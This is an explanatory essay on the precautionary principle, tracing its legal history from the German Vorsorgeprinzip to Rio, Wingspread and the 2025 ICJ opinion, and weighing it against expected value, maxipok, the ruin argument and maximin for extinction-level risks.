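# Precaution and extinction risk: how to govern powerful technologies whose dangers are uncertain

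## What does the precautionary principle say, and where does it come from?

The precautionary principle is the idea that people may, or should, act against a serious possible harm before scientists have settled whether it will happen. Environmental lawyers and officials developed it from the 1970s onward, and it now appears in treaties on climate and the sea, in European Union law and in many national laws. People often shorten it to "better safe than sorry", but that leaves out a good deal of disagreement about how bad the harm has to be, how much evidence is enough and what to do in response. Because of this disagreement, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* has a plural title.

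Asbestos is a standard example of what supporters of the principle want to avoid. Builders and manufacturers used it in insulation, roofing and brake linings because it does not burn. Workers breathed in the fibres, but the resulting lung diseases usually take decades to appear, so for a long time people who wanted to keep using asbestos could point out that nobody had proved the link. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators often disregarded a chance of harm because they had no scientific proof of a causal connection, and by the time researchers had established one, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Asbestos is a single case that people cite because the warning was right, and a fair tally would also have to include warnings that were wrong.

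### From *Vorsorge* to Brussels

The term "precautionary principle" is a translation of the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which entered West German environmental policy in the 1970s. *Vorsorge* means provision, or care taken in advance. The Federal Immission Control Act of 15 March 1974 deals with air pollution, noise and the safety of industrial plants. Its purpose clause, which appears in the Umweltbundesamt's *Federal Immissions Control Act Event*, includes both protecting against harmful environmental effects and preventing them from arising. The federal government declared precaution a guiding principle of its environmental policy in a 1976 report and again in guidelines of 1986.

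The Umweltbundesamt's *Precautionary principle* (2021), a guide from Germany's environment agency, distinguishes precaution from an older duty of the state, the prevention of danger. Danger prevention applies once damage is foreseeable with a reasonable degree of probability. Precaution lets the state act earlier, while knowledge of the extent, probability and causes of the damage is still incomplete. The German idea also includes carefully conserving water, soil and air for later generations, which English speakers tend to forget.

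The German philosopher Hans Jonas went much further than the legislators. According to Christian Munthe's *Precautionary Principle* (2020), Jonas argued in 1979 for an absolute or very strong moral ban on risking the extermination of humanity, however unlikely the event. Human extinction was therefore part of the discussion almost from the beginning, even though the law developed around air and water pollution.

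The UN General Assembly adopted the first international text on precaution, the *World Charter for Nature* (1982), on 28 October of that year, with 111 states in favour, one against and 18 abstaining. Paragraph 11 calls on governments to avoid activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature. Activities likely to pose a significant risk must first undergo an exhaustive examination, in which their proponents must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Read literally, that would stop nearly all such activities, since hardly anyone fully understands the effects of a new dam, crop or chemical. But the Charter was a resolution and did not bind states, which may have made it easier to vote for.

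Ten years later, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro agreed on a much milder version. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) asks states to apply a "precautionary approach" according to their capabilities. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Most later treaties and court rulings on precaution draw on this sentence.

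Activists and scholars who wanted to go further than the Rio Declaration met in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) lists 32 participants, including scientists, lawyers, a farmer and a trade unionist. Another was Konrad von Moltke, who ten years earlier had explained the German principle to British readers and given it its English name. Their statement has no legal force. Its key sentence calls for precautions against any activity that threatens people's health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully proved some of the causal links. The next sentence places the burden of proof, meaning the duty to supply the evidence, on the activity's proponent rather than the public.

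In April 1999, the European Union's member governments asked for clear guidelines on applying the precautionary principle. The European Commission responded in part with its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Under the Communication, officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified a possible harmful effect and scientists have evaluated it as far as the data allow but cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Any measure must be proportional to the level of protection the EU has chosen, treat like cases alike and be consistent with measures already taken in similar fields. Officials must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops.

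The Commission was trying to satisfy two audiences. It promised trading partners who suspected disguised protectionism that the principle would never justify arbitrary decisions or a search for zero risk. It also promised European consumers that officials would not wait for proof of cause and effect, and would take account of even a minority of scientists if that minority was reputable. The permitted responses include a ban, a research programme, a public warning and, in some cases, a decision to do nothing. The communication also helps explain why asbestos went so badly. When harm appears long after exposure, cause and effect are hard to prove, but people can reduce the risk only at the time of exposure.

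### Rio and Wingspread side by side

Every precautionary rule has three parts. The harm condition sets how bad a possible outcome must be to trigger the rule, and the knowledge condition sets how much evidence of the threat is needed. The remedy is the measure the rule then requires, from monitoring to a ban. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel follows earlier writers in calling the three parts a "tripod", and he treats each as adjustable. Precautionary rules can therefore have very different economic effects. One would ban any activity that might possibly lead to irreversible harm. Another would apply only when there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and would then require only a switch to an alternative, if a feasible one exists.

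With the blanks filled in, the two best-known texts look like this.

| | Rio, Principle 15 (1992) | Wingspread statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | Threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Threat of harm to human health or the environment, with no minimum size |
| Knowledge condition | Less than full scientific certainty; no lower limit | Some causal links not fully established; no lower limit |
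| Remedy | Cost-effective measures, which states may not postpone merely because the science is uncertain | "Precautionary measures", of no stated kind, which "should be taken" |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent of the activity |
| Addressed to | States, according to their capabilities | Companies, governments, communities, scientists and other individuals |

The main difference between Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and the Wingspread Statement is that Principle 15 rules out only one reason for inaction, scientific uncertainty, while Wingspread requires action. Suppose a company wants to sell a new flame retardant, and a single laboratory study has linked it to liver damage in fish. Under Rio, a minister may not put off a decision until the science is certain, but she may still decline to act because the damage would be minor or because every available measure costs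 too much. Under Wingspread, she has to take some measure, and the company has to find the evidence.

The Wingspread statement is less drastic than its reputation. It calls for an examination of the full range of alternatives, "including no action", but does not demand an automatic halt of the kind the UN General Assembly voted for in 1982. On the reading of the reversed burden of proof that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends, a company must show safety up to some threshold before it may sell a product, whereas previously an objector had to show danger up to some threshold before anyone could stop the sale. The company does not have to prove absolute safety, which nobody could do. The Wingspread statement does not specify how high the threshold should be. Neither text specifies how much evidence is needed for a threat to count at all, and that gap becomes serious when the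 threats are speculative.

Philosophers usually call rules like Rio's weak and rules like Wingspread's strong. In Munthe's version, the weak idea is that acting on thin evidence may be acceptable when much is at stake. The strong idea is that people have reason to prevent a potentially very harmful activity until someone has shown that its risks are not too serious. Critics fault both versions in what Steel calls the dilemma objection. They argue that the weak version is true but trivial, because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong version is incoherent, because regulations can also do harm, so a strong rule may forbid the measure it demands.

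The charge that the weak version is trivial is about half right. In the abstract, nobody wants proof of a fire before fitting a smoke alarm. But regulators did wait for proof that asbestos was harmful, so a rule that stops them from citing uncertainty as a reason to delay is useful. The weak version still gives no basis for choosing between measures. A government could comply fully with Principle 15 by issuing a leaflet or by imposing a ban, as long as it didn't delay on those grounds.

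### A rule for choosing, a standard of evidence, a procedure

Some of the disagreement over the precautionary principle arises because people use it for different purposes. One use is as a rule for choosing an action. Several philosophers have proposed maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as the exact form of the precautionary idea.

Used as a standard of evidence, the precautionary principle governs what a regulator should take to be true while the evidence is incomplete. A scientist testing a chemical can make a false positive error, which is to find a harmless substance dangerous, or a false negative error, which is to find a dangerous one safe. Scientists ordinarily guard mainly against false positives, because a false claim, once accepted, distorts later work. A regulator has reason to fear false negatives more. Toxicologists have long allowed for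 this by taking the dose that animals tolerated in experiments and dividing it, usually by 100, to set an acceptable dose for humans. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people becomes 0.5.

John Harris and Søren Holm objected in 2002 that anyone who systematically discounts reassuring evidence will end up with distorted beliefs. This is a fair objection to a rule about what to believe, but it is much weaker against the toxicologists' practice of dividing by 100. Toxicologists can assume that humans are a hundred times more sensitive than rats, without believing it, and act on that assumption until better data arrive.

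The principle can be used as a procedure that sets out who must provide evidence, who gets a hearing and which arguments count in a decision. Principle 15 fits this use because it rules out one argument. So do laws in Europe and many other places that bar producers from selling new medicines, pesticides and food additives without prior approval. The European Commission describes such approval as one way of applying the principle, though it declined to make a general rule that producers must prove safety. Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much anyone finds out. A company has a motive to run tests if it must show that its product is safe, but may prefer not to know if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

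A country can adopt one of these uses without the others. For example, it could require prior approval for pesticides and then decide each application by adding up costs and benefits. Steel thinks a workable principle has to combine all three, under one overriding requirement that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. This requirement would exclude any decision rule that prevents action when the science is unsettled.

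### Expected value, and what happens when the numbers run out

The main rival to precaution is cost-benefit analysis, and it rests on the notion of expected value. To get the expected value of an option, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 per cent chance of a leak that would do £10 billion of damage, and a £60 million filter would remove that chance. The expected loss without the filter is £100 million, so the filter is worth buying. If the true chance is 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is £50 million and the filter is not worth its price. Cost-benefit analysis extends this reasoning to public policy. Analysts put a money value on each consequence, including lives and landscapes, by estimating what people would pay for it or what compensation they would accept for losing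 it. They weight these values by probability and recommend the option with the largest net benefit.

The people at Wingspread complained that, in practice, this method gives new products the benefit of the doubt. Whether or not they were right, the filter example shows its greatest weakness. The method's answer depended on whether the chance was 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, and for many new technologies nobody can say which figure is right, or whether either is close.

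Decision theorists therefore separate several states of knowledge:

- **Risk**: the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known. An insurer pricing car policies from millions of past accidents is in this position.
- **Uncertainty**: the outcomes are known, but their probabilities are missing or imprecise. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake. Scientists hold three different opinions on whether adding iron acetate would save it, and there are no odds on which opinion is right.
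- **Ignorance**: even the list of outcomes is incomplete. When manufacturers first sold chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants, damage to the ozone layer was on nobody's list.
- **Deep uncertainty**: the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model or the full list of outcomes. Engineers who must choose the height of a sea wall for the year 2100 face it when their models of the polar ice sheets disagree.

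Real cases seldom fit a single category. People facing the kind of scientific uncertainty that Principle 15 addresses usually have some vague sense of what is likely, which is more than they would have under "uncertainty" as decision theorists define it, but less than an insurer has. Disputes about engineered pathogens and advanced AI mostly involve deep uncertainty, because the experts disagree about the mechanism as well as the odds.

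An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Extinction risk is narrower and covers only the risk that no humans survive.

### Standing in law today

The principle's legal force varies greatly from country to country. In Germany it is binding. The Umweltbundesamt traces it to Article 20a of the Basic Law, the country's constitution, and to the 1990 treaty that unified the two German states. In practice, it lowers the standard of proof. The state can act on plausible or serious indications of a risk to the environment, and whoever is causing the risk must then refute them. The principle leaves the choice of response to the legislature.

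Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bases EU environmental policy on the precautionary principle. The treaty does not define the principle, so the courts have had to work out a definition case by case, and they give officials wide discretion. According to the European Commission, judges reviewing a precautionary measure ask only whether the institution made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. World trade law is stricter. Under Article 5(7) of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a member that lacks sufficient evidence may restrict a product provisionally, but it must seek the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

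The Commission asserted in 2000 that precaution had already become "a full-fledged and general principle" of international law. The International Court of Justice was more careful in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on climate change. It held that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the environment and to co-operate in protecting it. It placed the "precautionary approach or principle", together with equity and sustainable development, among the guiding principles for interpreting and applying the binding rules, rather than making it a third duty. The judges left the "polluter pays" principle out of the applicable law.

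In the opinion, precaution operates through the duty to prevent harm. That duty requires due diligence, which means a state must do what can reasonably be expected of it, given its means and what it knows. The International Court of Justice adopted the law of the sea tribunal's 2011 conclusion that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". A government that ignores a plausible warning can therefore breach a binding duty, even though precaution is not itself a separate duty. The standard of diligence rises with the probability and seriousness of the possible harm, and states must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge both, as far as their capabilities allow.

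In *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, a legal commentary on the opinion, Caroline Foster praises the judges for embracing the principle thoroughly and carefully. But climate change did not test the principle much. The judges treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science, and they found that greenhouse gas emissions are already causing significant harm. The opinion's passages on uncertainty will matter more in a later dispute where the scientific evidence is weaker.

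The opinion says that states should use readily available technologies to deal with a risk, but should use them "with prudence and caution" where they "pose further risks". Foster reads this as a warning against states acting alone, and suggests that it could cover attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. That would still concern harm to the environment, which is all that Principle 15 covers. A government that wants to restrict a laboratory experiment or an AI system because it might end humanity will find little in these international texts written for such a case, and will have to argue by analogy.

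## What changes when the possible harm is human extinction?

Lawmakers wrote the environmental rules for hazards such as a factory or product that harms some people or some part of nature. They assumed that doctors or ecologists would notice the harm and that the survivors would change the rules. Anyone applying those rules to extinction has to check which of these assumptions still hold.

| Feature | Environmental hazard | Extinction hazard | Case for precaution |
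|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Sometimes permanent, but people remain | Permanent, and nobody remains | Stronger |
| Learning from failure | Regulators can tighten rules after a first disaster | Only near misses and smaller accidents can teach anything | Stronger |
| Past frequency | Often some data from earlier cases or animal tests | No past case among humans | Stronger, but the threat is also harder to establish |
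| Compensation | Courts can make a polluter pay | Nobody is left to pay or to receive | Stronger |
| Baseline | A ban usually restores a state people have lived with | Other dangers to humanity remain | Weaker |
| Effect on other risks | Usually modest | Possibly large, in either direction | Weaker |
| Dependence on rivals | One country's restraint usually does some good | One developer anywhere may be enough | Weaker for a country acting alone |

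Environmental law already singles out irreversible damage, but when a frog species dies out, ecologists can study why and use what they learn to protect other species. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that people learned to handle epidemics, car accidents and poisonous foods by trial and error, which cannot work for a disaster with no survivors. He concluded that governments would have to act on foresight and accept the economic costs and moral drawbacks. He allowed for partial learning, since astronomers can learn about large meteorites from small ones, but he found no precedent for most of the serious risks.

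Nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction by counting past cases, because there are none. A betting market would not help either, because, as Bostrom remarked, nobody could collect on a bet that extinction will happen. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reasoned that because humanity has survived natural hazards, such as asteroids and volcanoes, for hundreds of thousands of years, they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred. That record gives little reassurance about hazards people have only recently invented.

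Theory can partly make up for the lack of precedent, but the theory may be wrong. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will destroy the planet. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their analysis contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times their figure. Bostrom thinks the possibility of such errors often accounts for most of a very small risk. But the lack of precedent also weakens the case for precaution, because it makes a real threat harder to distinguish from an imaginary one.

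Economists often defend a project by arguing that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, and the prospect of a lawsuit makes a chemical company careful. After extinction, no one would be left to receive compensation, so liability gives a developer no extra reason to avoid causing extinction.

Precaution has a less safe baseline to fall back on when the possible harm is extinction. Banning a pesticide normally returns a river to something like its earlier condition, but banning a technology that might end humanity still leaves people with nuclear arsenals, pandemics and asteroids, some of which the technology might have helped to control. Bostrom wrote that without technology the chances of avoiding existential risks would be nil, but this is largely true by definition, because he counts a permanent failure to develop technology as an existential disaster. His later point about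 humanity's long survival suggests that a pause of a few decades would add very little natural risk of extinction in the narrow sense. Other human-made dangers are a more serious worry about pausing.

Restraint by one country also achieves less when the possible harm is extinction. Bostrom contrasted ozone-destroying chemicals, for which an imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough, with microscopic self-replicating machines, for which a single breach could be fatal. He asked what a majority of countries would gain by banning such machines if less scrupulous ones went ahead. He concluded that a powerful state or coalition should be prepared, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refuses to regulate, even if that country has attacked nobody, but should use no more force than the threat requires. Neither the Rio Declaration nor the Wingspread statement proposes anything close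 to this, and a principle that can lead to war needs a much better account of evidence than either text provides.

### Jonas and the heuristic of fear

Hans Jonas's essay *Technology and Responsibility* starts from a change in what people can do. He recalled a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* about human cleverness. The farmer ploughs the earth and the fisherman nets the sea, but both trust nature to recover. As long as it did recover, moral rules could deal with neighbours and contemporaries and leave the distant future to fate. Modern technology can damage the whole biosphere, and its effects reach further than anyone can predict.

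In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas added that human beings have a duty to preserve life, including human life. He took the fact that living things strive to go on living to show that existence is better than non-existence. He thought the duty fell to human beings because they can now destroy life on a large scale. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes the resulting command that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become a stake in a gamble.

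The last step concerns forecasts of a powerful technology's long-run effects, on which experts will disagree. When humanity's existence is at stake, people should give the gloomy forecast more weight than the hopeful one. Wrongly trusting the hopeful forecast could lead to extinction, whereas humanity can survive without the improvement it would forgo by wrongly trusting the gloomy one. Jonas called his method a heuristic of fear, in which people picture in detail what a technology might do and then train themselves to be frightened on behalf of those who are not yet born.

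In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) finds that Jonas's thinking differs greatly from the precautionary principle, which some writers credit him with inventing. Under the principle, officials take provisional measures and adjust them as the science improves. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away and that the mere possibility of the worst case was enough to justify a restriction, so a restriction based on his view might never end.

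Guillaume also thinks that Jonas never established the metaphysics he relied on, and that he left unclear how a democracy could put his ethics into practice. The gap in the metaphysics is a limited problem, because many people with no view on whether nature has purposes would agree that nobody may gamble with everyone's life. Conflicting forecasts are a bigger problem. Suppose one expert warns that a virus from a vaccine laboratory will escape and kill everyone, and another warns that a natural virus will do so if the laboratory closes. Both outcomes are possible and equally bad, so a minister would have to ask which is more likely, but Jonas had set likelihood aside.

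Jonas also thought it unjust to mock alarmists when the disaster fails to arrive, because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". That is fair when people acted on the warning. But if we excused every failed forecast this way, we could never find out that a forecaster is unreliable.

### Bostrom's maxipok rule

Bostrom also gives humanity's survival special weight, but he keeps probabilities in the calculation. His 2013 paper borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and civilisation could continue for a very long time. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war.

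Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. On these assumptions, an existential catastrophe would be so much worse than other disasters that reducing its probability should dominate the choices of anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. Because unselfish effort is scarce and people tend to put it into projects that merely feel good, he offers a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

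If a government puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 3 per cent with some technology permitted and 2 per cent with it restricted, maxipok favours restriction, because the rule is to maximise the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it would not separate the two policies on that ground, since extinction is possible under both. Bostrom's example of a danger that no policy removes is a vacuum collapse that could already be spreading from a remote galaxy. He adds that under maximin we "ought all to start partying as if there were no tomorrow", because the rule would favour whatever is most enjoyable if the end is near.

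If the restriction left other dangers uncontrolled and the figure under it were 4 per cent, maxipok would favour the technology. The rule is therefore less cautious than it sounds. In 2002 Bostrom himself wanted superintelligence early, despite its dangers, because he expected it to reduce other risks. He accepted what he took to be the core of the precautionary principle, that people must act on the risk as it appears from what they know. But he warned that stronger versions about the burden of proof easily become too simple.

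Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and one of his examples is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. By his definition, a ban effective and lasting enough to cause permanent stagnation would be in the same class of disaster as extinction, though someone concerned only with extinction has no reason to agree.

Maxipok's weakness is that it requires probability estimates. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent. In 2013 he reported that people who had studied the question typically put the risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, but he warned that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. When the totals are this uncertain, an estimated difference of one percentage point between two policies may be meaningless.

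### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) wanted a rule that would work without probabilities. Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former trader who writes about rare events, and Rupert Read is a philosopher. They took the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance, where it means a loss that puts the player out of the game for good.

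1. Some actions carry a chance of ruin for humanity or for life on Earth, and no recovery from ruin is possible.
2. Anyone who takes a small risk of ruin, survives and keeps taking it will eventually be ruined. If taking it once is reasonable, so is taking it again.
3. Ruin lasts for ever, so its cost is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite cost, outweighs every finite benefit.
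4. Evidence of ruin arrives only when it is too late to use.
5. Scientists can still identify the dangerous actions, by asking whether harm would stay local or spread through a connected system.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that nobody should take such an action unless its proponents can show with near-certainty that it is safe. They leave all other risks, however bad, to ordinary risk management. This precautionary rule applies only to extreme harms, but it requires little evidence of danger and imposes a severe remedy. It would not stop anyone from crossing the road, because a pedestrian's mistake does not endanger the rest of humanity. They would also leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, because the damage from an accident is limited and engineers have studied those limits.

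They also treat scepticism about scientific models as a reason for caution. They argue that someone who distrusts climate models should expect a wider range of outcomes, including more terrible ones, and that unusually good outcomes cannot make up for ruin. This holds if the distrust widens the range in both directions, but not if the sceptic has found a flaw in the model that predicted the danger.

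The arithmetic behind the claim about repetition is short. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is

S = (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1 per cent and n = 1,000, S is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 0.37.

| Exposures at 0.1 per cent each | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
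| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

If humanity keeps taking a risk of extinction, making the risk smaller only delays extinction. At a risk of one in ten thousand per exposure, the chance of survival falls to 37 per cent after 10,000 exposures. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, an essay on Rupert Read's website, compares this to jumping off a two-storey building, which a person may well survive once but not an unlimited number of times.

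### Replies to the ruin argument

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and engineers learn enough from each exposure to halve it, the risks add up to only 0.2 per cent, and the chance of surviving an endless series is about 99.8 per cent. With independent exposures, eventual ruin is certain only if the risks add up to infinity.

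It also assumes that the risks are independent. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as a real existential risk given what people knew at the time, although the outcome was physically impossible. The risk was that physicists had misunderstood the atmosphere, and the first explosion largely settled that question. If the chance was 0.1 per cent, a thousand similar explosions would have left the chance of surviving that danger at about 99.9 per cent, not 37. Worries about new technologies are often at least partly worries that scientists have misunderstood something.

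Taleb and colleagues reply that a "one-off" risk is rarely the last. A society that accepts an independent 0.1 per cent risk of extinction from each of a thousand inventions has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all, even if it runs each risk only once. This arithmetic supports keeping the total risk small, but it does not by itself require each risk to be zero. A society content with a 90 per cent chance of survival could accept a hundred such risks.

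Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear weapons expose humanity to some risk of extinction every year, whatever anyone decides about the next invention. If every option carries some chance of extinction, and extinction is infinitely bad, then permitting a technology and banning it both have infinite expected harm, and we can't choose between them on that basis. Taleb and colleagues respond that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so people may treat natural risks as practically zero. Yet they accept that mass extinctions have occurred, millions of years apart. The risk is therefore tiny but above zero, and by their own reasoning any risk above zero is infinitely bad. If they let people ignore a small enough probability, then the size of the probability matters after all, and it is more useful to ask which option carries less total risk.

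The cost of extinction is probably not infinite. The Earth will not stay habitable forever, and Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the future lives at stake, 10¹⁶, is enormous but finite. Taleb and colleagues also prefer removing a threat to adding a countermeasure, because countermeasures have side effects. That is sensible for many human activities, but stopping an asteroid requires a countermeasure.

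The fiercest dispute is over genetically modified crops, the argument's original target. Taleb and colleagues hold that engineered plants spread uncontrollably, that farmers grow them as single crops over vast areas, and that they skip the long local testing that weeds out mistakes in traditional breeding. Critics deny that ruin is possible. The Parrott Lab, a plant-science group at the University of Georgia, interprets the feared scenario as one super-crop displacing all others and then falling to a disease, so that humanity starves. It objects that no crop variety grows everywhere, because each has to suit the local temperature, day length and soil, and that adapting a plant to a region takes far more genes than any known transfer could move. It adds that plant diseases are mostly confined to particular conditions, and that if such a crop were possible, conventional breeders could produce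 it too.

These objections deal with starvation, but Taleb and colleagues also fear slow damage to health and ecosystems. The biologist Trevor Charles asked them for examples of a mechanism. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) pointed to cascades in banking, power grids and epidemics, and maintained that the principle does not need evidence of harm. They added that many of the citations Charles wanted were irrelevant, since a gambler who wants to understand roulette consults a probabilist, not a carpenter. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015), who is generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective, liked that reply.

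The comparison holds for the theorem but not for its application. A probabilist can work out what happens to a gambler who keeps playing a wheel with a ruinous pocket, but someone has to inspect the wheel to see whether it has one. For crops, that means asking biologists. Taleb and colleagues cite a 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences that ranks breeding methods by how likely they are to cause unintended genetic effects. The report ranks mutation breeding, which uses radiation or chemicals to alter a plant's genes at random, as the most likely to do so, above every form of gene transfer on the list. Taleb and colleagues reply that they might order the list differently if it covered whole organisms and ecosystems, but that is also a biological claim.

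Engineered viruses fit the argument much better. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest mice accidentally produced a mousepox strain that, by Bostrom's account, killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. Because a virus copies itself and passes from host to host, no one disputes how a local accident could become a global one. Whether any such virus could kill every human is still an open question for virologists.

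## How should one choose when probabilities cannot be trusted?

Decision theorists have proposed several rules that do not require the kind of probability estimates that Bostrom's maxipok needs. The rules are meant for a government whose experts can list the possible outcomes but cannot agree on how likely any of them are.

The simplest is maximin, the rule of taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The chooser doesn't even need numbers, as long as she can rank the outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with two options and two scenarios:

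| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin selects option A, because its worst outcome is 6 and option B's is 5. The chooser gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If scenario 1 had a probability of 99 per cent, option B would be worth 14.9 on average and option A only 6.99. Hardly anyone would then choose A, unless the difference between 5 and 6 were critical, for example if a patient dies at 5 and lives at 6. Maximin is far too cautious to be a general rule, and its defenders have mostly tried to say when it applies.

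### Gardiner's four conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner made the best-known attempt in 2006. He borrowed from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice, and proposed that a chooser may follow the rule when four conditions hold:

1. She cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or has only very insecure estimates.
2. She cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
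3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes she cannot accept.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner uses insurance as an everyday example. A householder who insures against fire pays a premium she hardly misses and avoids a loss she could not bear.

The probability that a new technology will cause extinction usually cannot be estimated reliably, because there are no past cases to count. But if physicists have good reason to put the chance of disaster below one in a trillion, they know a good deal about how likely it is, even without an exact figure.

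The condition about gains is much harder to meet. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It lists extinction as the consequence of wrongly continuing that work. A country that wrongly halted would forgo economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and might fall behind countries that did not sign. Most people care about the medical benefits. About 60 million people die each year, so if a technology could prevent a tenth of those deaths, banning it for ten years would result in about 60 million deaths that it could have prevented.

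In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) points out that most policy choices involve serious differences between the outcomes that are not disasters. If maximin applies only where those differences are unimportant, it will hardly ever apply, and people who use it anyway will be ignoring differences that matter.

Jonathan Aldred suggested in 2013 that the condition can be met even when the gains are large, provided the worst outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. Extinction is the most plausible such outcome, so Aldred's reading lets maximin apply to many more technologies. But anyone who uses this reading to defend a ban assumes much of what they have to show. A patient who will die without the new cure may reasonably ask why her death counts as a forgone gain, while her death in an extinction counts as part of a loss that no gain can outweigh.

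Extinction is unacceptable on almost any view, so the condition that the rejected options have unacceptable possible outcomes seems easy to meet. But maximin is attractive because it guarantees an acceptable minimum, and a ban on one technology can't guarantee that while other dangers to humanity remain. A supporter of the ban could reply that only the danger added by the technology should count, which may be sensible but is a different rule from maximin.

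How much evidence makes a threat realistic is a large, separate question. Even if a threat is realistic, the four conditions fit some technologies much better than others. They fit an experiment to make a deadly virus more contagious, if scientists could learn nearly as much from a harmless strain, but they are a poor fit for a general-purpose technology with large medical uses, because people care a great deal about its benefits.

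Greg Bognar objected in 2011 that Gardiner's principle is unnecessary. He argued that treating all outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected value gives the same verdicts wherever the four conditions hold, and that this method can also be used everywhere else. But equal probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If the list is "the technology is safe" and "the technology is lethal", the chance of death is one half. Splitting the safe case into "safe and useful" and "safe and useless" lowers it to one third, although nobody has learned anything. Hansson calls this kind of mistake the tuxedo fallacy, after casino gamblers, who know their odds.

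### The dying lake

Decision rules that don't use probabilities can still lead to different choices. In *The Limits of Precaution*, Hansson (1997) tested maximin on the example of a dying lake, which officials can treat with iron acetate or leave alone. One group of scientists thinks only the treatment will save the lake, another thinks the lake will recover without it, and a third thinks the lake will die even with it. Hansson assigns −5 to the harm the treatment does to land animals that drink the water, and −12 to the death of the lake.

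| Value | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Under maximin, the officials do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing (−12) is better than the worst outcome of treatment (−17), which is a dead lake with sick animals around it.

Under minimax regret, one chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how far an option's value falls short of the best choice in hindsight. To calculate it, the officials subtract each option's value from the best value in the same column. If the treatment would have saved the lake, for example, doing nothing leaves them with −12 when they could have had −5, a regret of 7.

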